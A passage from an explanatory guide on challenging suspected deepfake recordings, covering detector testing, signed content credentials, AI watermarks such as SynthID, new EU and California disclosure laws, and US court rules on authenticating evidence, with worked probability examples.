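Both should collect verified recordings anyway, because an examiner can use them to measure how well a detector performs in this dispute, which is far more informative than an accuracy figure from a vendor's website. The examiner sets aside, say, 50 short genuine clips of Owen that are new to the detector. With his permission, the examiner also clones his voice with several current tools and makes 50 fakes of the same length. All 100 clips then go through the same email or messaging system as the disputed one. If the detector flags 40 of the fakes and 5 of the genuine clips, it flags fakes 8 times as often as genuine clips.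 If it then flagged the disputed clip, Owen's manager's estimate of the probability that the clip is fake would rise from 20% to 67%.

The detector might do worse on the actual forgery if the forger used a tool that the examiner did not try. Testing 50 genuine clips also gives only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Even if the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a detector that caught every fake would be only about 17 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine clip.

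The comparison recordings have to be beyond dispute, or the other side will say Owen chose the ones that suited him. Recordings that somebody else held before the dispute began are best. He should include recordings of different moods and situations from around the time of the alleged remark, and keep the original files and their hashes. He should give them to the examiner privately, because a public archive of clean speech would be ideal material for the next clone. The expense is the examiner's time. Building and testing a model takes specialist work that few private people could commission, but controlled tests of an existing detector should cost less.

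### Detection in the field

WITNESS, a human rights organization, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which received the filmed clip of Israeli strikes on Tehran. Its cases resemble Owen's more than the examples in a benchmark do, but they are unusually hard, so they can't be used to estimate a general error rate.

An incident in Myanmar shows why people thought such a service was necessary. In March 2021 the country's military broadcast a video of a detained politician, Phyo Min Thein, accusing Aung San Suu Kyi of corruption. His voice sounded unnatural and his mouth did not seem to match the words. People ran the video through an online detector and shared the result, which rated it as very probably fake. Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, wrote in Wired that year that the video was more likely a real recording of a forced statement. Poor video quality had caused a false alarm,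 and members of the public could not tell how far to trust the detector's score.

In his 2023 talk *When AI can fake reality, who can you trust?*, Gregory described three audio clips that the Force had examined. For a clip from Sudan, the experts used a model trained on more than a million examples of synthetic speech and concluded, with little doubt, that the recording was authentic. They could not reach a conclusion on a clip from West Africa because it came from Twitter and had background noise. The third clip was leaked audio of an Indian politician, who said it was faked with AI. The experts built a model of his voice from almost an hour of his speech and concluded that the recording was at least partly real.

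That hour of speech is a useful figure for Owen because it shows how much experts wanted from one person in an actual dispute. But it also led them to reject the politician's denial. Anyone who supplies an hour of their own voice risks a result that goes against them, and being willing to take that risk is slight evidence of innocence.

Genuine material that looks fake remains a regular part of the work. Gregory presented it as one kind of case at a United Nations summit in July 2025, according to dig.watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025). WITNESS drew on the Force's cases for its TRIED benchmark, published the same year, and argues there that developers should judge detectors by more than accuracy. Its criteria include whether a tool explains its result, whether people outside wealthy countries can get and use it, and whether it works on their languages and on low-quality files. Ruth's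 employer also needs an explanation, because a score alone gives a manager nothing to check.

### Whether detection has a future

Companies that make the generators are pessimistic about detection. In May 2026, the chair of the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules planned further study of deepfakes in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the panel of experts that opened the committee's meeting in Boston on October 15, 2026. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that AI images keep improving and that she does not believe there will be a scientific method for detecting them. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so no universal check exists, and that she expects these systems to improve but never to be fully dependable. Devin Norder, who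 works on product management at Meta, said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media, and that this output is now quick and cheap to make.

These statements are narrower than the headlines about them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) applied the warning to all deepfake evidence, but Anderson's prediction, as Brinsa reports it, was about images. Norder's point was about human eyes and ears, and the listening experiments described earlier largely support him. Anderson and Norder also both work on labeling systems, which become more important if detection fails. Brinsa considers their view honest and well informed, but calls it "a prediction, not a proof".

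Others on the panel have spent years building detectors. V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University co-wrote *Perturbed Public Voices*, which found that current audio detectors fail on realistic fakes and that better training data corrects much of this failure. The panel also included James Horan of NIST, the US standards agency; a digital forensics expert witness; and Farid, by then at Dartmouth College.

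In June 2026, Farid said "I feel like I'm going blind" because he had begun to fail his own tests of telling real media from fake, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times profile. He told his students at Berkeley that he was still confident in his abilities as an investigator, but he worried about speed. An analysis takes time, the average social media post gets half its attention in under 90 seconds, and he thinks a fake has had its effect within 20 minutes. In July he said that deepfakes were now evading tools he had created to spot them, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). Farid co-founded GetReal Security, which sells deepfake detection, so he has no commercial reason to exaggerate the technology's failures.

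Speed matters less in court, so for Ruth's lawyer the more important question is whether there will still be anything left to find.

Mathematics gives part of the answer. Imagine every possible test of a recording, and take the largest gap any test achieves between the share of fakes it flags and the share of genuine recordings it flags. Call this gap V. A detector that flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips shows that V is at least 0.8. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can rank fakes above genuine items:

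chance of ranking a random fake above a random genuine item ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2

"Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" proves a limit on the accuracy of any detector, and the proof works for any kind of data, including recordings. The limit depends on V, a measure of the statistical difference between fake and genuine recordings that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If V is 0.8, a detector given one fake and one genuine recording can pick out the fake at most 98% of the time. If generators improve until V is 0.1, the limit falls to about 60%, and at 0 it is 50%, the same as guessing. Sending fakes and genuine recordings through the same messaging app can reduce V but never increase it, so forwarded clips will become undetectable sooner than original files.

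Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a small gap between real and generated material is enough for detection, given enough material. A weak clue that appears in every second of a recording becomes strong evidence over an hour, provided the seconds are reasonably independent. On this view, Anderson could be right about single images and four-second clips like Owen's, while long recordings remain detectable for years.

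The limit also depends on what the detector compares. A generator may produce speech that is indistinguishable from human speech in general but still get one person's speaking habits wrong, because it worked from only a few seconds of their voice. A detector built for that person can therefore still find large differences when a general detector finds almost none. Those differences will shrink too if forgers train on hours of the person's recordings, which are easier to get for a president than for Ruth.

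## Signed recordings and watermarks

Detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, but two other methods rely on marks added deliberately. A camera can attach a signed record of where a file came from, and an AI tool can hide a signal in its output. Either mark is usually better evidence than a detector's score. Owen's anonymous clip probably has neither, so he also needs to know how much weight to give a missing mark.

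### How a camera signs a file

Content Credentials are signed provenance records attached to a file. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose explainer describes the process. Suppose the client who met Ruth in Denver on March 3 photographed her at lunch with a phone that supports the standard.

1. The camera app saves the photograph and lists some facts about it, such as the phone model, the time, and that the picture came from a camera.
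2. The app computes a hash of the photograph and adds it to the list.
3. The phone signs this record with a private key, a secret number stored in the phone. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can practically forge one without the private key.
4. The phone attaches a certificate, in which a recognized authority vouches that the public key belongs to that company's camera app.
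5. If the client later crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second signed record, which lists the crop and includes the first record.
6. Ruth's employer opens the file in a checking tool, which computes the hash again, tests the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

If somebody has altered even one pixel without adding a new record, the hashes will not match. This can happen innocently, for example if the client cropped the photograph in a program that doesn't support the standard. The employer also has to trust part of the edit history. A cropped file no longer contains the full photograph, so the tool cannot recompute the original hash and relies on the editing program having checked it at the time.

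Certificates expire, and a dispute may start years after the lunch. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, therefore combines signatures with trusted timestamps, like the one Ruth could get for her diary. The timestamp lets someone checking later confirm that the certificate was valid and unrevoked when the phone signed the recording.

### What a valid credential leaves open

A valid credential shows which device or program signed the file and that the file has not changed since, but not that the scene was real. The client could have photographed a woman who looks like Ruth, or staged the lunch on another day with the phone's clock set wrong. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) says that credentials are evidence of how a file was produced, and that the event and the caption still need independent support. Credentials don't normally identify the photographer either.

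A camera will also sign a photograph of a fake displayed on a good monitor, and both the signature and the recorded time will be genuine. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to prevent this by checking that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat display. Apple's system scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors, but Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the analysis looks for photographed screens.

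Apple's design is otherwise the most careful so far. On the iPhone 18 Pro, the user switches the camera into a special mode, and the image sensor itself signs the raw data before any software can access it. The phone stores the result as a digital negative. If the user "develops" it, Apple's servers check the signatures and return a viewable picture that nobody can alter unnoticed, which the user can show beside the edited version. The system also records both the earliest and latest possible times of capture, whereas an ordinary trusted timestamp gives only the latest. Ruth would need to tell the client to save the negative, because the phone otherwise deletes it 30 days after development.

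Signing systems can also fail. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on August 27, 2025, for photographers who requested a certificate through its cloud service. It had confirmed a flaw by September 4 and soon suspended the service. Adam Horshack, who found the flaw, later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

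The revocation also invalidated the credentials on genuine pictures, and Nikon told photographers they could no longer use them as proof of provenance. Yet Horshack's pug picture still passed in common verification tools, because they did not check for revoked certificates by default. It failed when he made them check. Anyone who relies on a credential in a dispute should therefore ask whether the tool checked for revocation.

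The problem extends beyond Nikon. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image with a valid credential from Google's Pixel camera, and a clip that YouTube had wrongly labeled "captured with a camera".

Even so, a valid credential on the video of Ruth would badly hurt her case. Suppose 2% of genuine phone videos and 0.1% of fakes carry one, because a few forgers film a screen or defeat the camera's security. A credential is then 20 times as likely on a genuine video, and it would lower her employer's estimate that the video is fake from 20% to about 1%. Her best response would be to use the time and device model in the record, which provide the commitment she wanted from her colleague before revealing where she was. If the camera signed the video at 3:10 p.m. on March 3 and she was provably in Denver, her colleague could no longer say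 that the date on the wall was wrong. He would have to explain how his phone filmed her when she was 900 miles away, and the obvious explanation would be that it filmed a screen.

Credentials can do more to support Ruth's own evidence. A signed photograph of the lunch is harder to dismiss as a fake than an unsigned one, but the client would still have to confirm what it shows.

### What a missing credential is worth

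C2PA designed its standard to help people prove where genuine files came from. An impersonated person instead has to prove that a file without a credential is fake. The missing credential doesn't prove this, because forgers don't have to sign their files and nearly everyone else's recordings are unsigned too.

The arithmetic is simple if no fake carries a camera credential. When 2% of genuine phone clips carry one, 98% do not, so a missing credential has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.98, or about 1.02. When 95% of genuine clips carry one, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. For a manager who starts at 20%:

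| Genuine clips that carry credentials | Likelihood ratio of a missing credential | New estimate that the clip is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 20.3% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 80% | 5 | 56% |
| 95% | 20 | 83% |

The percentage in the first column has to be for clips that arrived by the same route as the disputed one. If a messaging app discards credentials, a forwarded clip will have none whether it is fake or genuine, and the ratio is 1 even if every phone signs its recordings. Owen's clip came as an email attachment. Email normally leaves attached files unchanged, but nobody knows what happened to the clip before it was emailed.

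Ruth knows whose phone supposedly made the video, so she doesn't have to rely on a general percentage. She can ask her colleague for the phone's model and 30 other videos he filmed that week. If all 30 carry credentials and the disputed one does not, it very probably did not come straight from that camera app. He might have trimmed it in a program that dropped the credential, but then he should still have the signed original. If none of the 30 carries a credential, the lack of one on the disputed video isn't evidence either way.

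Waiting for adoption to rise may not help Owen, because forgers will then have more reason to obtain a credential by filming a screen. Suppose 95% of genuine clips carry credentials and 10% of fakes do. A missing credential would still be 18 times as likely on a fake as on a genuine clip. But a person whose impersonator obtained a credential would be much worse off, since it would lower a manager's estimate that the clip is fake from 20% to under 3%.

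Widespread adoption of credentials would also disadvantage honest people who record with old phones. Asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe", then says that it doesn't intend to create two classes of media and that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has credentials. But once nearly every genuine file has them, a fair judge can't strictly follow that advice, because their absence is evidence that a file may be fake. It's better to ask why a particular file lacks them.

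### Who signs at the end of 2026

The situation in the last row of that table is a long way off, particularly for video. According to Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel*, Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone with Content Credentials for photographs in its own camera app, and Google has been extending them to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

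Apple (2026) offers its Reference Image for photographs taken on iPhone 18 Pro models, which start at $1,199. Users have to turn it on, and at launch it could not capture images in the European Union or China. It uses Apple's own signed-picture format, so a C2PA checking tool may not be the right one for checking it. Sony's service for photographers covers only still images as of December 2026, and none of these products would sign a four-second voice memo.

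Not every platform that could show credentials does. YouTube labels clips whose credentials indicate that they were recorded with a camera, and Gregory lists TikTok among the companies that use C2PA. Windows Report says Meta plans to support credentials. Google is adding C2PA checks to its Gemini assistant first and to Search and Chrome later, so a manager may soon be able to check a file without installing anything.

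Elsewhere the record is often lost in transit, like other metadata. C2PA addresses this by storing a second copy online. A checking tool can then use a hidden watermark in the picture, or a fingerprint computed from its appearance, to find the stored record when the attached one is gone. This works only if the device or program that signed the file set this up in advance.

### Watermarks in AI output

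AI companies can watermark what their tools produce, which is far more useful to an impersonated person than signed recordings are. A watermark is direct evidence that AI made or altered the recording, so Owen doesn't have to argue from a missing signature.

The most widely used watermark is Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures. One neural network, the encoder, makes invisible changes across a finished image. A second, the decoder, learns to recognize those changes even after somebody has resized, cropped or compressed the image. Google trains the two together, rewarding the decoder for telling marked images from unmarked ones and limiting how much the encoder may change the picture. The mark can also hold a short message, for instance to distinguish one company's tools from another's.

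Gowal and colleagues tested how well marks survive ordinary sharing by marking 10,000 photographs with SynthID-O, the variant Google supplies to partners. They then applied 30 common changes, such as compression, rotation and added noise. They set the threshold so that about one unmarked image in 1,000 would give a false alarm. The decoder found 99.98% of the marks on average, and 99.72% when each change was at its most severe. The next-best method in that harsher test found 83%. When several severe changes were combined, SynthID-O's detection rate fell to 98%.

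Google ran these tests on its own product, using images, and they provide little evidence about a voice clip that has been through a phone line. But they show why a watermark reader differs from a detector. The reader looks for a signal that its designers chose, so it can have a very low false alarm rate and still find most marks.

### Who can read the marks

*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that anyone who signs in has been able to upload files to Google's SynthID Detector since October 6, 2026. The Detector accepts images, video and audio in 20 formats and recognizes watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Google sets daily limits and bans bulk checking. It deletes each upload after the result but keeps a fingerprint of the file for 24 hours. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* adds that people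 can also check files in Gemini, Search and Chrome, and that the Detector will soon cover Apple.

The Detector gives one of two results. "Detected" means that a participating company's AI probably generated or edited the file. "Not detected" means that the software found no confident signal. This happens if the generator doesn't use SynthID or heavy editing has damaged the mark. Google asks users for the best-quality copy they have. It also acknowledges that the software can, very rarely, find a mark in a file that never had one.

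Suppose 30% of fake videos like Ruth's come from tools that the Detector covers, and the mark survives in nine out of ten of them. The Detector would then find a mark in 27% of fakes. If it found a mark in 0.1% of genuine videos, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 270 and raise her employer's estimate that the video is fake from 20% to about 99%. A negative result would lower it only to 15%.

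The Detector is less likely to help Owen. ElevenLabs, the company behind the voice in the Biden robocall, has agreed to use SynthID, according to Windows Report, but it was not among the four companies the Detector covered in October. A forger could also have used a downloadable voice model that adds no mark. If only one voice clone in 20 carries a mark the Detector can read, a negative result leaves his manager's estimate at 19%. The check is free and takes a few minutes, so it is still worth running, but the manager needs to understand beforehand that "not detected" is the likely result even if Owen is innocent.

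Other companies have their own marks and readers, as OpenAI's Shira Anderson told the Boston hearing. Owen may have to try many readers, but this is less likely to produce a false alarm than trying many detectors. If ten readers each wrongly flag one genuine clip in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one flags a given genuine clip is about 1%, compared with 65% for the ten detectors described earlier.

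When a user uploads a video clip of up to 90 seconds to Gemini, Google checks the sound and the picture separately and reports which seconds carry a watermark. A watermark in the sound alone would suggest that somebody put synthetic speech over real footage of Ruth. Gemini also adds its own reasoning to the answer, so her employer should look for an explicit statement about SynthID and ignore the rest of the chatbot's reasoning.

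### Marks on genuine recordings

"Detected" covers AI editing as well as AI generation, and people often edit genuine recordings with AI. Apple plans to add SynthID to most images that users edit with its AI tools. If Ruth's client used such a tool to remove a stranger from the background of the lunch photograph, the picture could carry the same mark as a complete fabrication. Ruth should tell anyone holding evidence for her not to edit it.

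A positive result on the meeting-room video is weaker evidence for the same reason. If 5% of genuine videos carried a mark from cleaning up the sound or lighting, the likelihood ratio would fall from 270 to about 5, and the employer's estimate would rise only to 57%. The colleague should say what editing he did before he learns the result, and hand over the unedited version. If he says he did none, a mark would be inconsistent with his account.

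Watermarks can also be forged. *Reject and Report* (2026) warns that an attacker who can put a valid watermark on any content could make an authentic photograph look AI-generated, and so increase the liar's dividend. It proposes a watermark whose detector reports an attempted forgery instead of merely rejecting it. Gowal and colleagues also address forgery, by tying each mark to the content of its image so that a mark copied from one picture is less likely to work on another. They suggest that a company could also keep fingerprints of what its tools have generated, and count an image as its own output only if it had the right mark and matched a stored fingerprint.

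A fair manager should therefore ask whose copy carries the mark. Owen had no opportunity to add a watermark to the file that the anonymous sender emailed directly to his manager, but a mark that appears only in a copy he supplied proves very little. In a serious dispute, Owen can ask the company to confirm the match from its own records, as he might when tracing the clip to its maker.

### Protection arranged in advance

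People who expect to be impersonated can sign their genuine statements. *Identity Assertion*, an extension to Content Credentials from Creator Assertions, lets a named person or organization add their own signature to a recording. This signature is separate from the camera's or editing program's, so a viewer can check both what produced the file and who vouches for it.

If a mayor's office signs 99 of every 100 official video messages, a missing signature on a video that looks official has a likelihood ratio of about 100 in favor of the video being fake. A journalist who initially saw a 20% chance that it was fake should now be 96% sure. A city could set up such a system at modest cost. The system fails if someone steals the signing key. It also needs a fixed routine, because a mayor who decides case by case which messages to sign could leave an embarrassing one unsigned to disown it later.

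Signing doesn't help disprove a recording that supposedly leaked. Nobody signs a remark they don't know is being recorded, so a missing signature is equally likely whether the recording is real or fake (a likelihood ratio of 1). Forgers can choose a format that nobody would have signed, as in the video of Ruth and the clip of Owen.

Coded lighting protects an event even when strangers film it. In *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025), LED lamps switch at 15 frames a second between two color mixtures that look like the same white light. People cannot see the switching, but ordinary cameras recording 30 to 60 frames a second can pick it up. The lamps can transmit 128 bits in a ten-second clip, enough for a code that identifies the place and the time.

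A venue would keep a private log of its codes. If a video supposedly shows the mayor speaking there at 8:15 p.m., an examiner extracts the code and compares it with the log. Examiners use mains hum in much the same way, but a venue can make its own signal strong enough to read. If the code were readable in 90% of genuine phone videos from the hall, a video without one would be about ten times as likely to be fake as genuine. The 90% is an assumption, so before relying on it the venue should measure the real figure with its own lamps and several phones, and include videos that have been through the usual apps.

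A face swap made from genuine footage of the event would keep the right code, because the light in the rest of the room has not changed. A system that Cornell University researchers published in 2025 partly solves this. Its lamps vary slightly in brightness, in a pattern that looks like random noise. Someone who knows a lamp's pattern can recover from the video a rough picture of the scene as that lamp lit it, and an altered area of the video will not match that picture. The researchers used up to three lamps with different patterns in one scene, which makes a consistent forgery harder.

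Neither system protects audio recordings, and both require someone to install lamps before the event. That is reasonable for a debate stage or a courtroom. Employers could also install them in meeting rooms, but few would do so to protect a sales director whom nobody has impersonated yet.

### What the law now requires

Laws that took effect in 2026 should make marked fakes more common. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains that it requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a form that software can detect. People and businesses that use AI to make deepfakes generally have to disclose it. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of these transparency duties.

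Generators on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to comply with the marking rule, according to the law firm Cobalt. That grace period has only just ended. Companies don't have to mark content that was already in circulation. The European Commission adopted guidelines on July 20, and a voluntary code of practice covers how to mark content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, FEDIL reports.

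California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) became operative on the same day, August 2, after AB 853 postponed it from January. It applies to AI generators that are available in California and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, and offer users a visible one (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

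The providers must also offer a free public tool that checks whether their own system created or altered a file. AB 853, whose text Sidley reproduces, requires the tool to output any provenance data it finds about the system. This is the most practical part of either law for Owen, because he can run his clip through the tool of each large voice-cloning company without a lawyer, a subpoena or the sender's name. The tools won't identify who made the clip, but a positive result would give him grounds to ask the company to preserve its records.

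From January 1, 2027, large online platforms in California must detect whether content carries provenance data in a recognized format, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. This requirement is separate from any duty to remove a fake. The law also applies to sites that host AI models for download starting in 2027. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users include a hidden disclosure in what they record.

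People may not turn on signing where it is optional, and the 2028 rule covers only devices that a company first produces for sale in California from that year on. Even if every new phone signed automatically from January 2028 and people replaced their phones every four years, the share of phones that sign would not reach 95% until late 2031. For several years, then, a lack of credentials will remain a poor argument that a recording is fake.

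Neither law helps Owen much in his hardest cases. California's rules don't cover a voice-cloning service with under a million users. State authorities enforce the act, and private individuals can't sue under it when a company fails to mark its output. A forger who downloaded a voice model that doesn't mark its output before these rules applied can keep running it at home.

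## Opposing the recording in court

Suppose a company that bought the defective product sues Ruth for fraud and offers the meeting-room video to prove that she knew about the defect on March 3. The company is now the proponent and Ruth the challenger. She wants the judge to exclude the video before a jury sees it, because jurors who have watched it may be unable to disregard it.

### Why "that is her voice" is usually enough

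Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test for authentication in US federal courts, and most states have a similar rule. The buyer needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what the buyer claims, even if the judge doesn't believe it herself. Furman contrasts this standard with the one for most other questions of admissibility, where the proponent must persuade the judge that a fact is more likely than not true.

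The difference matters when the evidence conflicts. Ruth's colleague testifies that he filmed the video and that the woman in it is Ruth. Ruth answers with her boarding record, the restaurant payment and the Denver client. The judge might think there is an 80% chance that the video is fake, but she would usually admit it because a reasonable juror could believe the colleague. Ruth can then use her evidence only to persuade the jury to disregard the video.

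Rule 901's examples of sufficient proof include testimony from a witness with knowledge and the opinion of someone who recognizes a voice from having heard it before, even just once or over the phone. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, the 2026 Virginia case in which a man declined to deny under oath that a recorded voice was his, the federal court held a hearing on the claim that the call was a deepfake. Testimony from someone familiar with the voice was enough to authenticate the recording, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' May 2026 agenda book.

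Such a witness's testimony is much weaker evidence than the rule implies. Tang and Groh's listeners accepted clones as the right speaker about 86% as often as they accepted genuine recordings. At that ratio, a witness who says "that is her voice" would lower an estimated 20% chance that the recording is fake only to 18%. A spouse or close colleague may do better than those listeners. But Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, objects to the result in *Burnley* because a deepfake can fool people who know the voice.

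The danger may be greatest in emergency hearings, where the impersonated person is often absent. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse. A judge there would sign a restraining order "every single time", he said. A person in that position would lose access to their home before they could challenge the recording.

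### Two courts, two answers

The defendant in *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa case mentioned earlier, could raise only the general possibility of a deepfake. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing and her body, and identified the defendant by a distinctive tattoo on his hand. Brown adds that police never recovered the device that made the video or established its digital history.

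The defense argued that only someone who had witnessed the abuse or could explain how the recording was made could authenticate the video. It also invoked the best-evidence rule, which generally lets a party use a copy unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic, and argued that modern AI raised that question. The trial judge admitted the video, the defendant argued to the jury that it was fake, and the jury convicted him.

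On October 9, 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It held that the woman's detailed identification was sufficient and that speculation about AI did not raise a genuine question about this video. That seems right on the evidence. Deepfake technology exists whether or not a particular video is genuine, so its existence has a likelihood ratio of 1. It may affect the judge's starting estimate of whether a video is fake, but it cannot distinguish this video from any other.

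The bedroom and the tattoo were enough evidence, but somebody with photographs of them could put both into a fake. To contest such a video, an innocent defendant would need something specific, such as a record that places him elsewhere or a tattoo in the video that differs from his own in some detail.

New York's highest court was more suspicious of matching details in *Matter of M.S.*, which it decided 4–3 in February 2026. A party in a family court case had offered videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The majority held that nobody had properly authenticated the videos, although the furniture in them matched the real room. It reasoned that most fabricated videos use real places and people and alter only what the maker wants to change. It also cited the technical skill of a party who had held the videos.

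Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that there was no evidence of fabrication. In her view, the majority would require anyone offering a video to prove it was not a deepfake, probably with an expert, whenever the other side alleged that it was. Judge Troutman asked how a proponent could do this if circumstantial evidence no longer counted. The dissenters may be reading the decision too broadly, but on their reading Ruth would be much better off in New York than in Iowa, because the buyer could not rely on the room looking right. But a parent with a genuine recording of abuse, no money for an expert and no original file would be much worse off.

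### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

Under the federal committee's working draft of Rule 901(c), a judge would ignore an unsupported claim of "deepfake", much as Iowa's courts did in *Amyda*, but evidence supporting the claim would raise the standard the proponent has to meet.

Ruth would first have to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication", meaning enough for a reasonable person to find that somebody used generative AI to make all or part of the video. She would not yet have to convince the judge. If she succeeded, the judge would exclude the video unless the buyer persuaded the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft's explanatory note, a knowledgeable witness would not ordinarily be enough at this point, because the witness may have been fooled.

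A judge who starts with a 20% estimate that the video is fake would exclude it once the combined evidence from Ruth and the buyer reached a likelihood ratio of 4, because the chance that it is genuine would then be 50% and the buyer needs more than that. A judge who started at 5% would need a ratio of 19. The table assumes a 20% start and no further evidence from the buyer beyond a witness who recognizes Ruth.

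| Ruth's evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance the video is genuine | Rule 901 now | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anyone can make a deepfake" | 1 | 80% | Admitted | Admitted without an inquiry |
| A listener who thinks it sounds like AI | 1.9 | 68% | Admitted | Probably admitted |
| A "fake" verdict from a well-tested detector | 9 | 31% | Usually admitted | Probably excluded |
| Her alibi, if the date might be wrong | 18 | 18% | Usually admitted | Probably excluded |

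The draft would change nothing for the person in the first row, but it could decide whether the jury sees the video in the last row. Brinsa notes that even if a video passed both steps, the person opposing it could still challenge it in front of the jury.

### What the draft covers

The draft would apply to documents as well as sound and pictures, including documents that courts normally accept without a witness, such as newspapers. According to Brinsa, the draft makes an exception for a party who presents a recording as a fake, as Ruth might if she sued the person who made it.

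Its most awkward limit is that it covers only "generative artificial intelligence". Rebecca Delfino, a law professor whose report persuaded the committee to use that phrase, argued that "artificial intelligence" alone would also cover harmless tools. A party could then demand an inquiry into genuine security footage because somebody had sharpened it with AI. Capra accepts that the narrower phrase may leave some fakes out, but he thinks fakes made with other kinds of AI will be easier to catch with standard tools.

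But an impersonated person may be able to prove that a recording is false without knowing how somebody made it. In the Pikesville case, Catalin Grigoras concluded that the clip of the principal was not an original recording, but could not say whether AI or a human editor had produced it. On that report alone, a judge might decide that the principal had not shown the use of generative AI and apply the low standard of Rule 901 instead. A spliced recording of real words would stay under Rule 901 even if the challenger proved the splice, and the harm to the speaker does not justify treating it differently from an AI fake.

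The draft also requires reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise, so that the proponent can respond. Capra considered a fixed deadline of perhaps 30 days but preferred a flexible one, because a party may discover signs of a fake late, and some recordings appear only during the trial. Ruth should still object as soon as she receives the video. In *Freedman Normand Friedland v. Cyrulnik*, a federal case in New York, a party's expert report challenging a video was late, and it is hard to tell from the court's order how the challenge would have fared on its merits.

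English rules put more pressure on the challenger. In most civil cases, a party who receives a document from the other side, which can include a recording, is taken to admit that it is authentic unless they serve notice requiring the other side to prove it at trial. The deadline for serving notice can be as short as seven days after disclosure. In Canada, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that federal judges received updated guidance on AI tools and deepfakes in October 2026.

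### Eight facts that could support a challenge

The phrase "sufficient to support a finding" gives a challenger little idea of what evidence to collect. In a memo of September 15, 2026, Capra proposed adding a list of eight supporting facts to the draft's explanatory note. Brinsa reports the list, and the right-hand column below adds an answer an honest proponent might give to each fact.

| Fact that could support a challenge | Possible innocent answer |
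|---|---|
| Missing or odd metadata | A messaging app removed it |
| Inconsistent timestamps | The phone's clock was wrong, or the file uses universal time |
| Unexplained edits or traces of compression | Somebody trimmed or forwarded the file |
| No native file, only a copy | The owner replaced the phone |
| A gap in the chain of custody that allowed tampering | Few people keep such records |
| Faults in the sound, or in its timing with the picture | A wireless microphone or a poor connection |
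| The proponent is known to use generative AI tools | So do a great many other people |
| Independent evidence that contradicts the recording | The date is wrong |

Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The others concern the file's history and the circumstances around it. This fits the experiments in which people judging by eye or ear did little better than guess. The list does not include a detector's score, but it does not bar Ruth from offering one through an expert.

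The facts differ greatly in strength. Independent contradiction is by far the strongest, since Ruth's alibi had a ratio of 18 even after allowing for the chance of a wrong date. A missing native file may mean almost nothing if the recording came through a group chat. *Amyda* suggests this, although the Iowa court was not applying the federal draft. The court called the challenge speculation even though the prosecution had no recording device and no digital history. A judge who treated the list as a checklist could open an inquiry into nearly any forwarded video.

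Evidence that the proponent had access to AI tools is useful only when it is specific. By late 2026 a large share of people use such tools, so almost any proponent would have a chatbot account. If the buyer subscribed to a face-swap service two days before the video appeared, that would be strong evidence.

### Whether the rule will arrive

Capra's main argument for the draft is that a good challenge has too little effect under the present standard. Once a witness has recognized the voice, the recording normally reaches the jury, even if the evidence against it is strong. He also thinks judges will be better than jurors at identifying deepfakes, especially as judges see more of them.

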